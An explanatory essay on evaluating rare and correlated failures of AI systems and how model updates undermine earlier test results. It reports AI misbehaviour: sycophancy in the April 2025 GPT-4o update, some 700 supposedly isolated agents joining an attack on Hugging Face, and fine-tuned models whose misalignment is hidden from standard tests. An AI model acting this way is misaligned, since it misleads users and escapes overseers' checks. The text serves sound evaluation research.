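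Even innocent rewording can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A user who tries different wordings and keeps the best is therefore sampling from a different distribution than the one the developer tested. Once that user posts the successful wording online, a query that used to be one in a billion could arrive thousands of times a day within a week.

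Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt, and suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release. This should work reasonably well for ordinary customers, but it will work less well for attackers because they respond to the new model's own weaknesses. To prepare for attackers, a developer also needs testers who search for failures, though such a search doesn't show how often the failures will occur.

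### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

Most of the follow-up work has made rare probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed harmful sentence with a judge model that can recognise any harmful answer. To avoid sampling tens of thousands of answers, they altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model writes a harmful answer with probability one in 100 and the original would write it with probability one in 100,000, the answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. But it requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually can't use it on a commercial model.

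They then used these estimates to forecast the worst risk among new queries, with good results. But this was an easy test of extrapolation. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment set (70%), so the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set and contained other wordings of the same requests.

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on the inputs instead. In templates for school mathematics problems, they found that failures clustered on a few values. The fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of one model's errors on a problem about coloured balls. They sampled such values more often, corrected for the oversampling, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate failure rates. On another template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that would not show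 up in an ordinary benchmark score.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, using only a model's replies. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the extreme case has a probability of one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used this method to measure excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, a program generates the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so they don't resemble a sample of real requests. The researchers warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

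Better measurements could improve the inputs to the original forecast, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests its own estimator could, but they can't add the missing kinds of request. None of these studies compared a forecast with a released model's logs, so the method's accuracy over a billion real requests remains unknown. Williams and colleagues did make that comparison, but for more common misbehaviour.

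## Shared errors among copies of one model

Suppose a company employs 10,000 buyers, and each has a 1% chance of breaking an agreement with a supplier in any given week. If the buyers fail independently, the company can expect about 100 broken agreements a week, and between 80 and 120 in about 19 weeks out of 20. If the company replaces the buyers with 10,000 copies of a model that has the same 1% failure rate, the average is still 100. But a week with 1,000 broken agreements, which was practically impossible before, may now happen occasionally, because whatever misleads one copy tends to mislead the others.

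### How correlation limits averaging

Let p be the chance that any one instance fails, n the number of instances, and c the correlation between the failures of any two of them. If we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, each instance's result has a variance of p(1 − p). The overall failure rate is the average of n such results, so its variance combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to c × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives

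variance of the failure rate = p(1 − p) × ((1 − c)/n + c)

The term containing n shrinks as the number of instances grows, but the final c doesn't. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of AI traders by Ross, So and colleagues (2026), calls this remainder a floor. The table shows the standard deviation of the failure rate, in percentage points, when p is 1%.

| Instances | Independent failures (c = 0) | Slightly correlated failures (c = .05) |
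|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.2 |

If errors correlate at only .05 between instances of a model, the failure rate of a million instances varies as much as that of 20 independent ones. Studies of related models lose effective sample size in the same way, but here the loss applies to the behaviour of a single product.

The standard deviation doesn't show how bad the worst week could be. Suppose 6% of copies fail in one week out of six and none fail in the other five. Now suppose 0.95% fail in nearly every week, but all copies fail together in one week out of 2,000. Both patterns have an average failure rate of about 1% and a correlation between copies of about .05. A company could probably tolerate the first pattern, but the second would cause a total failure about once every 38 years.

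Employees can also make the same mistakes as each other, since a bad manager or a misleading training course can affect a whole department. But they differ in experience and judgment, so if a company employed 10,000 buyers, one misleading email would be unlikely to cause them all to make the same mistake.

### Why copies fail together

Instances that have no contact can't influence one another. If they receive the same conversation, they fail independently, like separate rolls of the same loaded die. Their failures are correlated because some conversations are much more dangerous than others. For copies that all receive the same input, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use the formula

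c = (variance of the failure probability across inputs) / (p(1 − p))

The purchasing agent broke its agreement in 20 of 1,000 supplier conversations. If it had a 2% chance of failing in every conversation, the variance in that chance across conversations is zero, and so is c. If it always fails in those 20 conversations and never in the others, c is 1, and every copy would fail in any of those 20.

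But if each copy receives a different conversation, drawn at random, about 2% of copies will fail in either case, and their failures will be independent. The correlation in a deployed product therefore depends on how much the copies' inputs have in common at any one time. It rises when a supplier sends the same message to thousands of customers, or when the product's instructions change. Such shared changes seem to matter, since the typical misbehaviour rate in OpenAI's logs varied more from week to week than from one release to the next. To estimate c, a developer needs failure rates from many separate weeks, which it won't have before release.

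Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the correlation between copies' right and wrong answers to the same question. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion weights on mathematics, science and general knowledge, in teams of up to 30 copies. The correlation ranged from .53 to .97 and averaged .78. At that average, 30 copies provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

Increasing the number of voting copies from two to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time, but the other copies usually outvoted the correct ones.

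When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave models rough numerical estimation problems, errors shared by a model's copies made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging any number of copies could remove only the other 13%. Combining guesses can work much better with human crowds. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the median guess of visitors to a fair came within 0.8% of an ox's true weight, because their errors largely cancelled out.

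These correlations may be higher than they would be for leading models in normal use. Most of the models had to answer before giving any reasoning, and the two that reasoned first had an average correlation of .66, compared with .81 for the rest.

Asking one judge model the same question repeatedly, such as whether an agent broke its agreement, is also little better than asking once. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

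### Different models, same mistakes

A company could instead buy models from several developers, so that one catches another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests this will help less than the company might hope. It analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the rates were 60% and about 33%.

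Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. It is more worrying that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who wants a reliable second opinion would naturally choose an accurate model, which makes shared errors more likely.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of the shared errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, models that answer correctly will all be marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a similar effect in their estimation problems. When they removed questions with implausible official answers, the average correlation between different models' errors fell from .63 to .41, which is still far from independence.

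*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judge models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If a developer uses a panel like this to check its purchasing agent, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

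Choosing less similar models reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' texts together. They also gave the models ten unrelated sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was .167 among the most similar pairs and .086 among the least similar. But the relation was weak for individual pairs, so a developer should still check whether two models fail on the same supplier conversations.

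### Rejected by every employer

Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this, which they called outcome homogenization:

homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, 16% of applicants will receive two rejections. If the employers apply the same algorithm in the same way, both will reject the same 40%. The ratio of the actual rate of double rejection to the rate expected by chance is then 40/16, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 means that double rejection is no more common than chance would produce.

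Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built from shared parts produce more homogeneous outcomes. On credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally did so, compared with models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so the difference would not have shown up in tests of each model's accuracy. Results were mixed when systems shared a large pretrained model. In the image tasks, models trained from scratch had more homogeneous outcomes than those built on a shared pretrained model.

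*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated hiring with 20 models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have received none. Some of the applicants who received no interview were presumably unsuited to the job, so rejecting them would not have been an error.

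Real hiring data show a smaller effect. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a vendor that scores people on how they play online games. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. In simulations, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of rejection from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

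For comparison, the researchers reanalysed a study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as independent decisions would predict. This fits the idea that separate human organisations make more varied mistakes than algorithms from one vendor. But the applicants were fictional and probably differed less in quality than real ones, which would make the decisions look more independent.

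*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm need not leave more people unemployed. If the number of jobs is fixed, a firm that loses its favourite candidates to competitors will move down its list. The simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* partly supports this. When each firm had only one vacancy, using the same model at every firm meant that applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, but the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired.

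This objection doesn't apply to the purchasing agent's customers. When one applicant misses out on a job, another can get it, but there is no limit to how many agreements copies of the agent can break.

### Copies that deal with one another

Copies may also meet as players in the same game or traders in the same market. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating. Each copy knew only that the other players were running the same model. The researchers scored results on a scale where 1 is the best possible joint result, 0 is a standard equilibrium for players who can't coordinate, and −1 is the worst result.

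Copies of one model tended to make the same choice, which helped in games that reward matching choices. In games that reward different choices, several open models scored below −.5. The two commercial models did well in most two-player games but weren't tested in larger teams.

The developer's cooperation test pairs a model with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players always choose alike, neither can get the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, so each earns most when both cooperate. Even a purely selfish model therefore has a good reason to cooperate if it expects its copy to reason as it does. Its score would be weak evidence of how it treats a supplier that reasons differently, so the developer should also test it against other models and scripted opponents.

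Shared behaviour among copies of one model can make market prices more or less accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one model. As the share of copies rose, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every copy the same commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were copies, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the copies to trade on the lower value, so the error arose partly because they followed a false instruction. Still, independent traders would be unlikely to all receive and follow the same bad advice at once.

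Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models traded more similarly, after accounting for their shared response to the gap between price and value. This finding is based on only seven models, and the 21 pairs they form are not independent observations.

Agents that communicate can make their errors more correlated by persuading or recruiting one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report led by METR, which evaluates AI models. A test that runs each agent alone can't measure this influence.

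### One test and one correction for every copy

Shared behaviour also makes each test much more informative. When a developer reruns a supplier conversation to estimate an AI buyer's chance of breaking its agreement, the result applies to every copy of that version in the same context, whereas an employer who tests one of 10,000 human buyers learns little about the others.

When copies of a model share an error, the developer can correct all of them by changing the agent's instructions or weights once and installing the new version everywhere. It can also rerun the conversation that caused the failure to check that the correction works. By contrast, if 10,000 human buyers misunderstand a contract clause, their employer has to retrain each of them, and some will forget or ignore the lesson.

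Correlated failures are also easier to notice. If the share of broken agreements jumps from 1% to 6% in a day, anyone monitoring the logs should see it quickly, and the developer can pause every copy while it looks for the cause. Detecting the problem quickly is less useful when the damage is immediate, as when a copy places an order that the company can't cancel.

These advantages depend on the developer finding the dangerous conversations, ideally before customers do. A mistaken correction also reaches every copy. Developers can reduce that risk by first giving a new version to a small share of customers and comparing its failure rate with the old version's over the same days. Any change in the suppliers' messages then affects both rates.

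## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when the tested system changes

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small share of users. Those users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

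OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year without changing the model's name. A sycophancy score from January 2025 was therefore for a version that ChatGPT no longer used by the time of the April update.

### From training to rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the fullest official account of the update. In part of the training for each update, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April version combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the new reward signals came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had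 been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. However, some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it.

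*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the *New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The A/B test included several candidate versions. The winner, known internally as HH, stood out partly because people were more likely to return to it every day. OpenAI's account and the *Times*'s differ on how clear the warning about sycophancy was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

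The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B test looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

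### Why good results before launch were misleading

OpenAI tested the combined version rather than relying only on results from an older model. But its tests didn't cover the behaviour that had changed, and it couldn't tell from its evidence on the separate changes how they would interact.

The A/B test also had a flawed criterion. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and product usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on measures like these, whether or not its advice has improved. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's conversations with ChatGPT develop over time.

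Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have been a reasonable sign of quality when models weren't trained on them. Once they became a training target, a model could raise its ratings by flattering users. A developer who had found a high validity coefficient for these ratings in earlier versions would have had little reason to trust it for this update, because the training could change how the ratings related to quality.

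People outside the company had a simpler problem, which was that their scores were out of date. Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy in many models, and the test has a validity coefficient of r for the versions tested. The developers then update their models. Let s be the correlation, across models, between behaviour before and after the updates. If the old test scores are related to the new behaviour only through the old behaviour, then

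correlation with the new behaviour = r × s

With r = .30 and s = .50, the correlation falls to .15. Even if s were 1, forecasts of the sycophancy rate would be too low if sycophancy rose equally in every model.

The update also reached everyone within about a day, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If an employer buys a bad training course, the problem usually shows up in the first group of trainees, before the whole staff has taken it. OpenAI's A/B test should have caught the update's problem in the same way. It probably failed because it measured the wrong things, since a larger trial with the same measures would have given the same result.

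### Changes outside the weights

The April update changed GPT-4o's weights. A developer can also change a product's behaviour without changing the weights, as OpenAI tried to do when it edited the system prompt on Sunday night.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, in the spring of 2026. In March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium so that it would respond faster, and users complained that it seemed less intelligent. Later that month, a bug began deleting the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the agent kept working without a record of why it was doing things.

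In April Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

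None of the three changes affected customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 that way in late March would have got results that were accurate for the API but misleading for Claude Code.

New tools can matter even more because they make new kinds of misbehaviour possible. A purchasing agent that can only draft messages can't place an unauthorised order, so if the developer later lets it place orders, its earlier clean record is no evidence of how it will use that ability. ChatGPT's calculator hacking likewise required a web browser tool.

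### Faults in the serving software

The software and hardware that run a model can also change its behaviour, sometimes unintentionally. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

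A workaround had hidden that third fault for months. Anthropic added it in December 2024 for a related problem, then removed it in August after fixing what it believed was the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Whether the bug appeared depended on details such as how many requests a chip was handling together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

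Anthropic's usual evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The first fault was hard to detect early on, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model normally completes 90% of tasks, and the fault cuts this to 45% on the requests it affects.

| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Runs needed before and after, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop |
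|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.6% | About 110,000 |
| 16% | 82.8% | About 350 |

The fault also affected some users much more than the average would suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms were much less affected. The fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

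A developer who reruns one fixed version thousands of times therefore has to check that the test servers behave like the ones customers use. Williams and colleagues suspected such a mismatch when their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong. After the three faults, Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Customers can also change a model. Many companies fine-tune one, meaning that they train it further on their own examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task in the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

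Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. They fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, since any fine-tuning can change a model somewhat. On the eight original questions, 7.5% of the insecure-code copy's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure-code copy's. The table shows four of their other tests, on which higher scores are better.

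| Test | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (accuracy) | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods (accuracy) | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| 240 unfinished sentences on topics such as power and violence (alignment score) | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests (share refused) | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The last row is the most worrying for a company that fine-tunes a model. A company that checked only whether the model still refused harmful requests would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

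Many models do not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each, changing only the random seed, which affects details of the training run. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Three others did so in only one run. The same training data can therefore produce different results in the same model, although one of those three only just missed statistical significance in its other run (p = .051). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment declined in all four models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights). Large models may be more susceptible, but the evidence comes from a few related models.

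Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that the effect is avoidable. In seven training runs that produced misalignment, they looked for the last saved copy that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. On average, those copies had already learned 93% of the task. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that a copy is safe. The method worked much less well when they trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned before learning 90% of the task.

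Other studies give reasons for caution about both the effect and its fixes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that reported rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge model and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also find that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a 14-billion-weight Qwen model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. Training on just 40 examples of good advice seemed to fix this, and further training on bad advice didn't make the model misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, more bad advice did bring the misalignment back, so the apparent fix was largely due to the length of the answers.

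A remedy for misalignment can also hide it from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the system prompt resembled the coding examples, the rate was 25%. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore also test it in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

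### Freezing, comparing and restoring versions

Employees rarely change this abruptly. A week's training in one task is unlikely to make an honest employee lie about everything else, so an employer can usually keep relying on last year's test results. But if an employee does change for the worse, the employer can't return them to how they were when they took the test.

A developer can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely. Schreiber and Goldstein could specify exactly which GPT-4o they had tested because OpenAI offered a dated version through its API. A dated name is much better than a product name, but it may not specify everything that affects behaviour. For example, faults at Anthropic changed how Claude behaved without any change to the weights.

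Keeping the old version also lets a developer run it beside the new one on identical inputs. Suppose the old purchasing agent breaks its agreement in 2% of supplier conversations and the new one in 3%. With different conversations for each version, the developer would need about 3,800 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the same conversations for both, much of the chance variation cancels out. If b is the share of conversations in which only the new version fails, c the share in which only the old one fails, and n the number of conversations, then

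variance of the difference = (b + c − (b − c)²) / n

If both versions fail in the same 1.5% of conversations, b is 1.5% and c is 0.5%, and about 1,600 conversations are enough. The developer would expect only the new version to fail in about 24 of them and only the old one to fail in about 8. The developer would probably learn more about the update from reading those 32 than from the two averages.

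However, the comparison depends on how the answers are scored. OpenAI's trials already included side-by-side preferences, which a flattering answer can win. To detect sycophancy, a developer has to score for it, for example by giving both versions the same bad business plan and checking which one points out the flaws.

The third advantage is that a developer can reverse a bad change, as OpenAI did in about a day. But restoring an old version also restores its faults. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI said the restored version gave more balanced responses, which may be true compared with HH. A rollback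 also cannot undo the effects of advice that users have already followed.

### What a validity claim should name

The claim "GPT-4o is not sycophantic" is too vague to test, because "GPT-4o" could refer to any of several versions in many products. A useful claim has to specify the weights (including any fine-tuning), the system prompt, the tools, settings such as reasoning effort, and the service that runs the model. It also has to specify the criterion, the kind of conversations and the period. For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that it broke 2% of agreements in a random sample of February's supplier conversations when run on the company's own servers with the weights of 3 March, the twelfth version of the instructions, high reasoning effort, and permission to send messages but not to place orders.

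A change to any of these is a reason to test again, but not always with the full set of tests. After a small change to the instructions, a developer might run a few thousand stored conversations through the old and new systems and investigate any difference. New weights or fine-tuning need much wider testing, including of behaviour that seems unrelated to the new training. New tools need new test conversations, because the stored ones contain no opportunities to misuse them. After its 2026 problems, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

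Customers often can't see these changes, so they also need to test on a schedule. A firm that rents a model could run the same few hundred conversations every week through the service it uses. This would catch a fault as common as Anthropic's at its worst, but not one that affected only 0.8% of requests.

Rerunning a test on an updated model gives a new score, but it doesn't show that the score still predicts behaviour. To check that, the developer needs new data on how the updated model behaves, especially if it trained the model on the test or on something similar. GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks in its first year, so a year-long validation study like those employers use would have spanned several versions. A developer with millions of conversations can measure common faults within days of a release, but the next version may arrive before it has enough cases to measure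 rare ones.
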